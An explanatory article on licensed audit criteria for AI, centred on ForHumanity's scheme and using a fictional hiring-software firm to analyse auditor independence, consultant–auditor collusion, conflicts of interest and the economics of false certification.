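# Licensed audit criteria for AI: auditor independence, collusion and capture

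## What does it mean to license audit criteria?

Audit criteria for AI are written requirements against which an outside auditor judges an AI system or the firm behind it. Some bodies that write these criteria keep the rights to them and require auditors and consultants to sign a licence before earning money from them. The owner of the criteria, known as the scheme owner, can then set conditions that protect the auditor's independence from the audited firm, which usually pays the auditor. The clearest example is Independent Audit of AI Systems, a programme of ForHumanity, a US charity founded in 2016 whose volunteers draft criteria for particular laws and uses of AI. Its licence explicitly forbids collusion between auditors and the consultants who prepare firms for an audit.

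Merrow, a company in Lyon invented for this example, sells software that scores CVs and ranks job applicants, and its customers have started to ask for a certificate. Merrow is the developer (EU law says "provider"), and a supermarket chain that uses the software to pick shop staff is the deployer. ForHumanity is the scheme owner, and it has a draft scheme for this kind of product. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026) has fourteen categories, from job seeking to separation, with CV scoring under recruiting and hiring. Merrow must meet the criteria only for the categories its product falls into. It must also hold a broader ForHumanity certificate at the same time, either the one for the EU AI Act or a general one on governance. The general scheme, ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance*, has separate versions for developers and deployers,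 which suggests that the supermarket could not rely on Merrow's certificate alone.

Merrow has never gone through an audit, so it hires a pre-audit consultant to help it set up the committees and paperwork that the criteria require. Then it hires an auditor. Carrier (2021), in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*, a guide by ForHumanity's founder, distinguishes the two firms by their contracts. The consultant, under a two-party contract with Merrow, discusses its advice with the company and keeps the work private. The consultant doesn't guarantee that Merrow will pass and isn't liable if it fails. The auditor has what Carrier calls a three-party contract, with Merrow and on behalf of the public. The auditor gives Merrow no advice, finds the system compliant or non-compliant, and is liable if it falsely asserts compliance. Here, the public is mainly the applicants whom the software ranks, and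 they don't sign the contract. Carrier doesn't say to whom the auditor is liable, or what a rejected applicant could do about a false certificate.

Two public bodies oversee this process. An accreditation body (COFRAC in France) checks that the auditor has the skill, staff and money to do the job. The regulator enforces the law on hiring software and hears complaints from the public. In the system that ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) describes, the regulator also accepts or rejects the audit criteria.

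### Judging against a fixed list

The auditor's work for Merrow is narrower than the word "audit" may suggest. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, call it a criterion audit: an independent, external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system "meets the requirements set by a normative framework", for instance a law. The criteria are conditions that an auditor can observe or verify, and the system has to satisfy all of them. Each must allow the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on the evidence. Lam and colleagues add that the criteria must be standardised and public, that the audit must aim at compliance or assurance and nothing wider, that auditors need standard training and accreditation, and that the results must come out at least in part. They count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the audited firm,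 or if the firm pays the fee under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. ForHumanity relies on the second arrangement. (The paper comes from inside the trade: all six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, and they had used the framework in audits of their own.)

In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditor learns how the system works, reads the documents the firm submits, and checks that they are true, for example by watching the firm rerun a calculation. The auditor then publishes a finding on each criterion. Lam and colleagues prefer that the firm run the tests and the auditor verify them, because an auditor who does the testing may not be able to judge it impartially. They concede that testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping.

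ForHumanity also follows this pattern. Its criteria are binary, and its *Independent Audit of AI Systems* bars auditors from certifying a firm as partly compliant. But each criterion is a "shall", a "should" or a "may", and Merrow can decline to follow a "should" and still pass if it documents that it accepted the risk and why. ForHumanity asks for less publication than Lam and colleagues do, because it leaves disclosure to the rules of each jurisdiction.

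In an open-ended evaluation of a model, by contrast, the evaluator looks for whatever might go wrong and reports what turns up. Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from risk or impact assessments by their output. An assessment may end in a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit has to end in an outcome, such as pass or fail, on which others can act. In one of their examples, a hiring tool displays candidates in pages, and the people on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. An open-ended evaluator might well notice this, but a criterion auditor has reason to pursue it only if some criterion covers it. Lam and colleagues' own criteria do, by requiring the firm to identify relevant risks of bias. Merrow's certificate would show the supermarket that Merrow met the listed criteria, and a harm that none of them covered would not affect it.

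The financial audit is the model for licensed audit criteria. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which the accounting industry set up in 1973, writes the accounting rules known as GAAP. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to follow them, and independent accountants check the resulting accounts. Carrier credits this division of labour with fifty years of public trust, though he is scathing about the all-male committee of seven from which the board emerged and says ForHumanity's open, crowdsourced drafting will serve the public better. He also expects AI criteria to change much faster than accounting rules, and AI auditors to work in teams because few people will master law, ethics and cybersecurity together. The analogy is weakest on compulsion. ForHumanity wants governments to endorse its criteria, as the SEC does with GAAP, but where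 they are not ready it seeks market adoption first, which it says is how GAAP began. Until a government endorses the criteria, a private contract has to impose many of the obligations that securities law imposes on accountants.

### Criteria, auditors and firms

"Licence" can mean several different permissions in this field, and confusing them matters because different bodies grant and can revoke them.

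ForHumanity licenses its audit criteria through a private contract that rests on copyright in the text and trademark in the name and logo. In its *Authored work acceptable use standards*, the charity claims the audit process, rules, definitions and branding as its intellectual property, including work donated by volunteers. That claim is broader than copyright normally allows, because copyright protects the wording of a rule but leaves others free to write the same idea in their own words. An auditor who copied the criteria without permission would infringe the copyright. Issuing home-made certificates under ForHumanity's name would instead infringe its trademark, which protects the sign by which customers recognise the scheme.

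Accreditation concerns the auditor and gives no right to use anyone's criteria. The British scheme for certifying digital identity services, which is not an AI scheme, separates the roles. According to *Certification* (2025), from the government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA), the office sets the rules for auditors, the national accreditation body UKAS assesses their competence against those rules, and the auditors evaluate the services. The auditor alone decides whether a service passes, but under OfDIA's *What are valid certificates under the UK digital identity and attributes trust* (2025), the certificate is valid only if the auditor followed the scheme's rules in issuing it. ForHumanity requires its auditors to have its licence, accreditation where the country requires it, and staff who have passed ForHumanity's own examinations. A state can also register or designate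 auditors itself under public law, without a scheme owner.

If Merrow needed a licence to operate, it could not sell its hiring software without the state's permission, much as a bank cannot operate without a banking licence. ForHumanity cannot impose such a requirement. If the auditor fails Merrow, Merrow can keep selling the product unless a law makes the audit a condition of sale.

### Who has to sign

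ForHumanity grants four types of licence, which cover auditors and pre-audit consultants, software platforms and tools, commercial teaching, and universities. A business needs a licence if it uses the scheme as the basis of a client relationship that brings in revenue or "a similar quid pro quo". Every licensee gets the same non-negotiable terms, and fees are due when the licensee receives its own revenue. Merrow's consultant therefore needs a licence if it sells help with meeting the certification criteria, but not if it offers only general advice on governing AI.

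Merrow and the supermarket probably need no licence to read the criteria and organise their own work around them. ForHumanity shows its audit rules to anyone who joins, and it expects companies to use the criteria in this way. None of the four licence types covers a firm's internal use, and neither company is selling the scheme to a client. This is an inference, though, because the manual's licensing rules contain no express exemption. ForHumanity also marks its criteria with a Creative Commons licence that permits copying with credit but excludes commercial use and the sharing of altered versions, and a company preparing a product for sale is commercial in at least some sense. By contrast, the *License for Standards Content and Software Developer Terms and Conditions* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body with its own standards, expressly permits the licensee to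 reproduce small quantities for its own non-commercial internal use. Merrow's position would change if it built the criteria into a compliance tool and sold that, since ForHumanity has a licence type for such products.

Before the audit, Merrow signs an Audit Engagement Letter, in which it agrees to use the mark only according to ForHumanity's standards. The logo may not be larger than Merrow's own, nobody may alter or rotate it, and it must be clear whether it refers to an audited company, an audited product or a provider of audits. On packaging, it must appear on the front and be smaller than the product's brand. Merrow may not use it as an endorsement, and wherever it appears, a disclaimer must state that a third-party auditor has found the company or product compliant. A certificate normally lasts twelve months. If Merrow misuses the mark, the auditor can warn it in writing and, if Merrow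 does not correct the misuse, withdraw the certificate.

It is unclear whether Merrow's permission to display the mark comes directly from ForHumanity or through the auditor. The rules on the mark call the certified company a "Licensee", but the manual has no licence type for such a company and requires it to sign only the engagement letter. If Merrow holds a licence directly from ForHumanity, the charity can enforce the display rules as a contract. If the permission comes through the auditor, ForHumanity may have to rely on trademark law or put pressure on the auditor. The Rainforest Alliance, which certifies farm products and their supply chains, avoids this problem. Under its *Getting Certified as a Supply Chain Organization*, the company seeking certification signs a licence agreement with the Alliance itself.

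### What the contract can reach

ForHumanity has no official authority over auditors, but it owns audit criteria that they want to use. Because it can refuse permission, it can set conditions. One bars an auditor from advising and auditing the same firm within twelve months, and another bars collusion. An owner can also reserve the right to withdraw permission. The IIA, for instance, makes its licence revocable and limits it to uses that comply with its ethical standards. A Creative Commons licence does not give an owner comparable control. *Appendix A — License* reproduces the summary of one closely related to ForHumanity's, which says that the licensor cannot revoke the freedoms as long as the user follows the terms. Those terms cover credit and commercial use, but not how an auditor behaves towards a client. A scheme owner that wants public criteria and well-behaved auditors therefore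 has good reason to add a commercial contract to the free licence, as ForHumanity does.

The threat of withdrawal matters more to an auditor when the certificate is worth more. An auditor with one ForHumanity client and fifty others would lose little if it lost the licence. If a regulator accepted only ForHumanity's criteria for hiring software, an auditor that lost the licence would be shut out of that market. Official approval would therefore give ForHumanity more power over auditors, but it would also make the charity somewhat less independent as an author, because once a government or regulator has approved a set of criteria, ForHumanity lets that authority alone decide whether to change them.

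The contract binds only those who sign it. ForHumanity has no say over an auditor that never wanted its licence, and it cannot prevent someone else from writing easier criteria. This already matters in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. ForHumanity trains auditors for that law, and Lam and colleagues wrote a separate set of fourteen criteria that go beyond its text. The law explicitly requires only one analysis, a calculation of whether the tool favours some groups by race, ethnicity or sex. Lam and colleagues also require the firm to put someone in charge of the risk of bias and to complete a risk assessment, because they doubt that the calculation means much otherwise. Another auditor could do only the calculation and still satisfy the letter of the law. A developer in Merrow's position that found ForHumanity's criteria too demanding would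 not need to corrupt a licensed auditor if it could hire another with fewer requirements.

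## Why might an auditor collude with the firm it audits?

Merrow's auditor has signed ForHumanity's licence, but Merrow still chooses the auditor and pays it. Suppose the auditor finds that the CV-scoring software fails one criterion. If it reports the failure, Merrow may go elsewhere next year. If it certifies the software anyway, it keeps the client and runs the risk that someone finds out. For an auditor that cares only about money, a false pass pays when

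q × V > p × L

Here q is the chance that the auditor loses the client by honestly failing it, and V is the value of keeping that client. p is the chance that someone catches the false pass, and L is everything the auditor would then lose, including damages, its licence and other clients.

In an example with invented figures, the auditor thinks it has a 50% chance of losing Merrow if it reports the failure (q = 0.5). It values Merrow's future business at V = $200,000, so honesty costs it $100,000 on average. Exposure of a false pass would cost it L = $2 million, so lying is profitable on average if the chance of exposure (p) is below 5%. At 2%, the expected loss from exposure is $40,000, and the auditor comes out $60,000 ahead by lying. At 6%, the expected loss is $120,000, and lying leaves it $20,000 worse off.

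Each kind of rule changes one or more of the four terms. For the case where lying pays (p = 0.02), the last column below gives the value at which lying would stop paying if nothing else changed.

| Term | Rules that change it | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| q, the chance that honesty loses the client | Someone else chooses the auditor; the firm cannot dismiss it mid-term | 0.2 |
| V, the value of the client | Bans on selling the client advice; limits on how long an auditor can keep a client | $80,000 |
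| p, the chance of exposure | Back-checks, published reports, protection for whistleblowers | 0.05 |
| L, the loss on exposure | Fines, liability, withdrawal of the licence or accreditation | $5 million |

Raising L by threatening larger fines costs little, but an auditor can't lose more than it has. If a small audit firm were worth $500,000, its expected loss at a 6% chance of exposure would be at most $30,000, and lying would be profitable again however large the fine. Limiting an auditor's tenure leaves it fewer years of fees to protect and raises the chance of exposure it expects, because it knows a successor will soon read the same files.

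### Buying the auditor's silence

So far Merrow has offered the auditor nothing. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) models what happens when it can offer something. A principal wants work done but cannot watch it, an agent does the work, and a supervisor partly observes the agent's performance and reports to the principal. In an AI audit, the principal is the public or a regulator acting for it, the supervisor is the auditor, and the agent is Merrow.

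If no payments are hidden, the principal only has to pay the supervisor a flat wage, whatever the supervisor reports. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can reward the agent as if it had seen the evidence itself.

This no longer holds once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and can hide faulty pieces but not invent them, while the principal sees only that the goods have arrived. If the principal pays more for a report of few faults, the engineer and the worker do best by always reporting few and sharing the money. The worker stops making an effort, and the principal would be better off without an engineer. Tirole presents this as an extreme case. If the principal can observe some other sign of quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that and benefit somewhat from the supervision.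 Merrow's case is worse in one respect, because Merrow pays its auditor openly and can hide a reward for leniency in the fee.

In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole analysed how much a regulated company would pay its supervisor for silence, as the Nobel Prize (2014) committee explains in its scientific background to Tirole's award. A company with low costs earns extra profit as long as the authority believes its costs are high. If the agency that supervises the company discovers the truth, the company will pay up to that extra profit to suppress it. A company whose costs really are high has nothing to hide and pays nothing. The authority can outbid the company by rewarding the agency for each damaging discovery, but the reward has to exceed the largest bribe the company would offer. Alternatively, the authority can reduce the extra profit, which gives the company less to protect.

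To apply the same reasoning to Merrow, suppose that failing the audit would cost it $300,000 in lost sales. At a 6% chance of exposure, a false pass would leave the auditor $20,000 worse off, and Merrow could easily cover that loss and keep most of the benefit. Threat alone would deter the deal only if p × L exceeded $400,000, which means a chance of exposure above 20% when L is $2 million. If the chance stayed at 6%, deterring the deal by reward would require paying the auditor more than $280,000 each time it honestly failed a firm. Such a reward would also tempt an auditor to fail firms that deserve to pass. Tirole avoids this problem by assuming that the worker can challenge an invented fault, so rewards suit criteria with hard evidence better than criteria that depend on opinion. A later paper by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction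 costs*, examines findings that the supervisor cannot prove. It arrives at a contract equivalent to one from a simple model with provable findings, although the difficulty of striking a secret deal then depends on the stakes and on how accurate the supervision is.

Official approval of a scheme strengthens the threat of losing the licence, but it also makes the certificate worth more to Merrow, which can then afford a larger bribe.

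Money is rarely the best way to reward a supervisor for colluding, because it leaves evidence. Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be favours, which the two sides enforce by continuing to deal with each other. He says a supervisor with long relationships with both the agent and the principal still tends to side with the agent, because the agent knows roughly what the supervisor saw and can tell whether it kept its side of the bargain, while the principal usually can't. Organisations respond by moving supervisors around, hiring outsiders for short assignments and using impersonal rules that leave the supervisor little discretion. ForHumanity's pass-or-fail criteria are rules of this kind. Tirole doesn't think independent auditors solve the problem, though. He points out that countries with a special corps to police the police still face the question of who watches the corps.

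A firm can pay its auditor to misreport a finding or, earlier, not to look for one. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes these two kinds of collusion. In the second kind, Merrow's auditor could accept the company's own bias test without watching anyone rerun it, and so have no failure to conceal. In the paper's model, the principal can ignore the second kind when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. That condition looks hard to meet where a proper test of an AI system takes weeks of skilled work.

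### Six ways in

The most direct reason is the audit fee. An auditor that gets a fifth of its income from Merrow might have to dismiss staff if Merrow left, so losing the client would cost it more than the profit on one contract. But Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite earlier research on financial auditing in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local audit office. A large client's collapse may also attract the most attention, in which case p and L rise along with V.

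Consulting raises V even if the audit stays the same. If Merrow also bought advice worth $150,000 to the auditor, V would rise to $350,000 and honesty would cost the auditor $175,000. A 6% chance of exposure would no longer deter a false pass, because the expected loss of $120,000 would be less than the cost of honesty.

Self-review gives an auditor another reason not to be honest, even if it expects no future fees from the client. If the auditor had designed Merrow's risk committee, failing the committee would mean telling Merrow that it had paid for bad work. The auditor might then have to refund the money or defend a claim.

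A rule that separates the pre-audit consultant from the auditor addresses self-review, but the two firms can still send each other business. The consultant wants its clients to pass, so it recommends an auditor that passes them, and the auditor recommends the consultant to companies that aren't ready. Neither firm has to mention leniency, and Merrow may know nothing about the arrangement. If the auditor fails Merrow, it risks losing all the clients the consultant sends. If the consultant sends it five companies, including Merrow, each worth $200,000, V is $1 million and honesty costs the auditor $500,000. Tirole's point about repeated dealings applies most strongly here, since Merrow sees its auditor perhaps once a year, while the consultant and the auditor may deal with each other every month.

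Jobs are harder to police. Tirole notes that defence contractors hire civil servants they have dealt with, and that a contractor can always say it was hiring for talent. An audit team leader who hopes to become head of compliance at Merrow has a private V that does not appear in the audit firm's accounts, so a rule on the firm's fees does not cover it. Moves in the other direction can bring back self-review, if someone who built Merrow's controls joins the audit firm and then assesses those controls.

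Finally, Merrow can shop around by asking several auditors how they would read a vague criterion and hiring the one with the most convenient answer. Every auditor may have answered honestly, and nobody has colluded in the ordinary sense, but the lenient ones get more work. The strict ones will notice, and q goes up for them. In *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems in other industries with lessons for AI, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn of auditors compromised by "selection, payment, or employment by auditees". HireVue, which makes hiring software as Merrow does, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting on that audit as a sign that a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls publication. Such control makes even an honest audit less useful to job applicants.

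### Bias without a deal

The argument so far assumes that the auditor knows the pass is false. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that it often doesn't. They describe "moral seduction", in which professionals fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, p × L does much less to deter false passes, because auditors who believe they are telling the truth don't expect to be punished for lying.

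Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. The first used 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later asked to be left out of the analysis. Each read five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half read that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a statistically significant difference. They also put somewhat more favourable values on the disputed items, but that difference was not significant.

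The effect was modest, at eight percentage points, but the prompt was also weak. No client existed, nobody had to justify an opinion and no fee depended on the answer. The participants also had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. However, the experiment can't distinguish sincere bias from a conscious guess about what an employer would want to hear.

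The second experiment tried to separate them. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file on a company called E-Settle. The agents advised their own side before the buyer and seller negotiated a price, and then gave the experimenter a private valuation that was supposed to be impartial. Agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figures by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors'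 value.

Some agents got a fixed $9, some got a share of their principal's result, and some could hope for future business from the principal. The private valuations did not differ significantly among the three groups. In their public advice, agents hoping for future business were less likely to endorse their principal's figure outright (17%, against about half of the others), but they were trying to be helpful, since about two-thirds of the changes they suggested made the figure more extreme.

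In the third experiment, another 112 people played the same game with a fixed fee for every agent, and Moore and colleagues varied how well the agents knew their principals. The sellers' agents again gave higher estimates than the buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. A few minutes of friendly conversation did not widen this gap significantly. Agents who never met their principals leaned towards them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but with only 56 agents this difference could be chance. The agents were also overconfident, as 57% accepted a bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

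In these last two experiments, the agents first argued for one side and then had to judge impartially, which is closer to self-review than to an ordinary audit. The results are therefore better evidence for banning auditors from auditing clients they have just advised than for any particular rule about fees. The groups were too small to show that fees don't matter, but the results suggest that some bias would remain without the financial reward.

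Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in a 2002 article that the usual reforms would not reduce auditor bias. According to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, they doubted that investors could properly allow for a conflict that an auditor disclosed, and thought that disclosure might even make the auditor more biased. They expected little from stricter standards, because even slight ambiguity leaves room for bias, and they did not think penalties were the solution.

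Binary criteria can still be ambiguous. Whether Merrow has appointed a risk committee is a matter of fact, but whether it has identified the relevant risks of bias is partly a matter of judgement. Still, Moore and colleagues deliberately picked cases that the accounting rules left open, so their results don't show how much bias remains when a criterion is clear. They also worried that auditors might be more pliable when they only had to approve the client's figure than when they had to produce their own first, but found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about Lam and colleagues' preference for having the firm run the tests and the auditor verify them.

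### The value of a good name

Economists argue against the fear of deliberate collusion on the grounds that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. The classic statement of this argument is *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo 1981). An auditor that already knows how a client works has an advantage over any newcomer, so the client brings in more than it costs to serve, and the auditor has a reason to lie to keep it. But the auditor earns a similar surplus on its other clients and could lose those too if the lie came out, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose by cheating.

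If every client is worth the same and all the others would leave after an exposure, V cancels out of the inequality. With n clients, a false pass is profitable only when q > p × (n − 1). The $2 million in the worked example is the value of ten other clients like Merrow. An auditor with four other clients would profit from lying if the chance of exposure were below 12.5%, while for one with 49 others the chance would have to be below about 1%. Higher fees do not change this, because they raise the gain from lying and the loss from exposure together. The argument applies to any auditor that wants to stay in business, even a dishonest one with no regulator.

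The audited firm may also prefer a strict auditor. Merrow wants a certificate to reassure supermarkets, and one from an auditor known for leniency would not do that. There is some evidence for this preference in financial auditing. In a doctoral thesis chapter produced with Angela Pettinicchio, Erinc found that companies favour auditors that do better in inspections by the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

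That evidence depends on a public inspector whose findings clients can compare. If nobody ever discovers false passes, p is zero and the size of the bond doesn't matter. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit report, people ask what the auditor missed, but a biased hiring tool may never prompt that question, because the applicants it wrongly rejects rarely learn why. The other clients also have to care that the auditor was lenient. Those that chose it for its leniency have no reason to leave when they hear that it was lenient to Merrow, unless their own customers hear of it too.

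The calculation changes again when one client provides a large share of an auditor's income. Suppose an auditor has one client worth $2 million and others worth $2 million together. With q at 0.5, lying for the big client is profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%. An auditor that specialises in the most advanced AI models could easily be in this position, because few companies build them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes in high-risk US industries and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where a few firms dominated the market and where the potential harm to outsiders was greater. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of advanced models, while private auditors under public oversight could do much of the work on governance and security. They described who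 audits in each industry but did not measure which arrangement works best.

Even a large auditor with many clients of similar size can fail to protect its reputation, because the whole firm shares that reputation but one partner often decides whether a client passes. If that partner's bonus depends on a single client, the partner gets most of the benefit of a false pass, while colleagues who had no part in the audit bear most of the loss. Arthur Andersen was one of the best-known names in accounting, but that did not prevent its failure over Enron.

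## What does ForHumanity's licence require of auditors and consultants?

Since reputation may not keep an auditor honest, ForHumanity tries to do so by contract. An auditor or pre-audit consultant that wants to earn money from the criteria must accept rules on whom it may work for, how it may find clients and who may inspect its files. ForHumanity does not appear to publish the licence agreement, so the best evidence of its terms comes from two other documents. The first is version 1.5 of ForHumanity's audit manual, which dates from 2023 and may not be the latest. The second is Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics*, which binds individual auditors and was written by the charity's ethics committee while he chaired it.

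One of ForHumanity's four types of licence covers both auditors and consultants. A firm that holds it may do both jobs, as long as it does them for different clients. The terms are identical and non-negotiable, so a large audit firm can't use its size to bargain for a looser rule on collusion, and Merrow gains nothing by looking for an auditor with a less strict contract.

A licensee also needs certified individuals on its staff before it can issue certificates or provide services that use ForHumanity's material. To become a ForHumanity Certified Auditor, a person must take a foundations course and at least one course on a particular law or use of AI, score 70% in the quizzes and pass supervised, closed-book exams. Certified auditors must keep their knowledge up to date. Certification doesn't require auditing experience, although ForHumanity says it can imagine asking for degrees and apprenticeships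 later.

### Advising and auditing the same client

A licensee may not give a client both an audit and pre-audit help within a 12-month period. The ban also covers the licensee's employees, contractors, subcontractors and other agents, so an auditor can't avoid it by having a freelancer provide the help. The manual does not mention parent or sister companies here.

A broader rule forbids an auditor to sell an audit client any other service. The auditor can't do Merrow's taxes or train its staff, even though neither has anything to do with the audit criteria. This keeps V, the value of the client, close to the value of the audit work alone. Merrow could still overpay for the audit, so ForHumanity allows only "reasonable audit fees". *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit at fair market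 value. Neither document explains who would judge the fee, and a market with few licensed auditors offers few prices to compare it with.

The manual presents independence as a legal term from "The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2001", which it says allows an auditor no payment from a client beyond reasonable audit fees. The Act dates from 2002, and it lets an auditor earn a good deal from a client on top of the audit fee. It forbids the auditor of a listed company to provide certain services at the same time as the audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, management, investment banking and legal services. The auditor may sell the company other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. Under certain conditions, the committee can approve small services late if together they come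 to no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year.

ForHumanity's ban is simpler and stricter than the law it cites. Nobody has to argue about whether a service is on the list, and a small company like Merrow doesn't need an independent audit committee to approve exceptions. But a federal regulator enforces that law, while ForHumanity can enforce its ban only through its contract. A total ban may also discourage good auditors. A firm that could earn $50,000 from auditing Merrow or $150,000 from advising it has to choose, and the best-qualified firms may prefer to advise.

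The manual also makes exceptions that fit badly with its own ban. When ForHumanity changes its criteria, the auditor "may choose to assist" the audited firm with guidance on complying. If Merrow is too small for a risk committee, it can give the committee's duties to a single officer through a Duty Designation Letter. The auditor prepares the letter for Merrow's board, chief executive and chosen officer to sign, then decides whether the arrangement is adequate, so the official procedure includes a small amount of self-review. The certification report should note that the arrangement increases the risk.

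### Advice from 13 months ago

Suppose a licensed firm finishes designing Merrow's procedure for assessing the risk of bias at the end of January 2027, and Merrow hires the same firm as its auditor at the end of February 2028. The 12-month rule allows the appointment because 13 months have passed. But the main evidence for several criteria may be a procedure that the auditor's staff wrote. If Merrow still uses it unchanged, the delay has not reduced the self-review. The firm may also have expected the audit fee while it was giving the advice.

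A gap of much less than a year between the two services might be enough. The manual forbids providing both "in a 12-month period", and the code forbids providing both in "the same" 12-month period, but neither defines when the period begins. If ForHumanity counted calendar years, a firm could advise Merrow in December and audit it in January. ForHumanity presumably means any 12 consecutive months, but it should state this explicitly.

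Other passages are stricter. Carrier and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a consultant may not audit a company it has advised, and they set no time limit on this ban. The manual's list of roles contains the same rule. ForHumanity could cite that list against Merrow's auditor, but the auditor would cite the more detailed rule, which according to the manual is the one in the licence agreements.

The code also has a rule for individuals. An auditor who helped create the work under audit should withdraw and tell the ethics committee, however long ago they did the work. The person who wrote Merrow's procedure therefore couldn't lead the 2028 audit, but a colleague could. The colleague has no personal pride in the procedure, but still works for a firm that might have to refund its fee if the procedure proved worthless. A better test would be whether the client still uses the advice. This test is harder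 to apply than a cutoff date, because someone has to find out who wrote each document and how much of it has changed.

### How many referrals are too many?

The code forbids auditors to pay referral fees for audit clients, but a consultant and an auditor can still reward each other with clients. To cover this, the anti-collusion rule forbids them "to regularly guide clients to each other excessively". ForHumanity explains that they might otherwise become too comfortable with each other's methods and expectations, and so less diligent. On that reasoning, habitual referrals can break the rule even without a corrupt agreement.

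The manual sets no numerical limit. Suppose a consultant prepared 20 companies for audits last year and 17 of them went to the same auditor. To decide whether that was excessive, ForHumanity would need to know how the companies chose. The consultant clearly guided them if it recommended the auditor to all 17, but it may not have guided anyone if it gave each company the names of three auditors and 17 picked the cheapest.

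ForHumanity would also have to decide whether one-way referrals count. Guiding clients "to each other" suggests referrals in both directions, and the auditor may have sent no clients to the consultant. But an auditor that only receives referrals could become just as comfortable with the consultant, and just as keen to please it.

The figure of 17 is hard to interpret without knowing the auditor's market share. If there were two equally popular auditors and each company chose at random, the chance that at least 17 would choose this one would be about 1 in 780, so the figure would be strong evidence that something other than chance was at work. If the auditor already did 80% of all such audits, the chance would be about 41%, and the figure would be almost no evidence of that.

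The share also depends on whose clients are counted. The 17 companies are 85% of the consultant's clients. They would also be 85% of the clients of an auditor with 20 clients, but only 10% for an auditor with 170. The auditor's dependence on the consultant matters more, because the auditor is the one who might issue a false pass. A limit on the consultant's share alone would not take that dependence into account.

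A limit on how many clients a consultant can send to one auditor would probably have to be very low to deter collusion by itself. Suppose an auditor gets 17 clients from one consultant, values each at $200,000, and would lose $2 million if someone exposed a false pass. If there is a 50% chance that the consultant would withdraw all 17 after the auditor honestly failed one, honesty costs the auditor $1.7 million on average, and lying pays unless the chance of exposure is at least 85%. If ForHumanity allowed the consultant to send only half its clients to one auditor, ten clients would be at stake, and lying would still pay unless the chance of exposure was at least 50%. With a 6% chance of exposure, lying would pay if the auditor depended on the consultant for more than one client.

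ForHumanity would also need to know who advised each audited firm, but the manual makes a firm's dealings with its consultant confidential, and an audit report doesn't have to include the consultant's name. ForHumanity could ask every licensee for a yearly list of referrals, but that would leave out advisers who don't need a licence because they sell only general help with AI governance. If one of them sent all its clients to a single auditor, ForHumanity could act only against the auditor.

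### Pass or fail

ForHumanity's other safeguard is that its criteria are binary. In *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, Carrier told the AI, Data & Analytics Network that binary rules let an auditor say with certainty whether a company complied. BABL AI, the audit firm where Lam and colleagues worked, makes a similar claim for its own criteria. According to its *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, this kind of audit removes ambiguity from the results and reduces the auditors' liability.

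If that is right, pass-or-fail criteria should also leave less room for favours. An auditor who writes an open-ended report can help a client by calling a problem "moderate" instead of "serious", and the dishonesty would be hard to prove. A ForHumanity auditor has to record that Merrow met a particular requirement and keep the evidence. Each criterion specifies the kind of evidence, such as a signed contract, an internal log, a detailed procedure, a public document or a physical test. The auditor may use a different method if it gives more assurance, but not if it gives less. If the criterion calls for a signed contract and the file doesn't contain one, anyone who opens it can see that the pass was false.

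The auditor must answer yes or no, but may still have to use judgement to decide which. Procedures must be detailed enough to show that they are complete and in use, and the auditor decides how much detail is enough. In a physical test, the auditor can read the records of an earlier event, watch a new one or run a technical check. ForHumanity supplies templates and thresholds as non-binding guidance. A strict auditor might reject Merrow's log of complaints as not detailed enough, where a friendly one would accept it.

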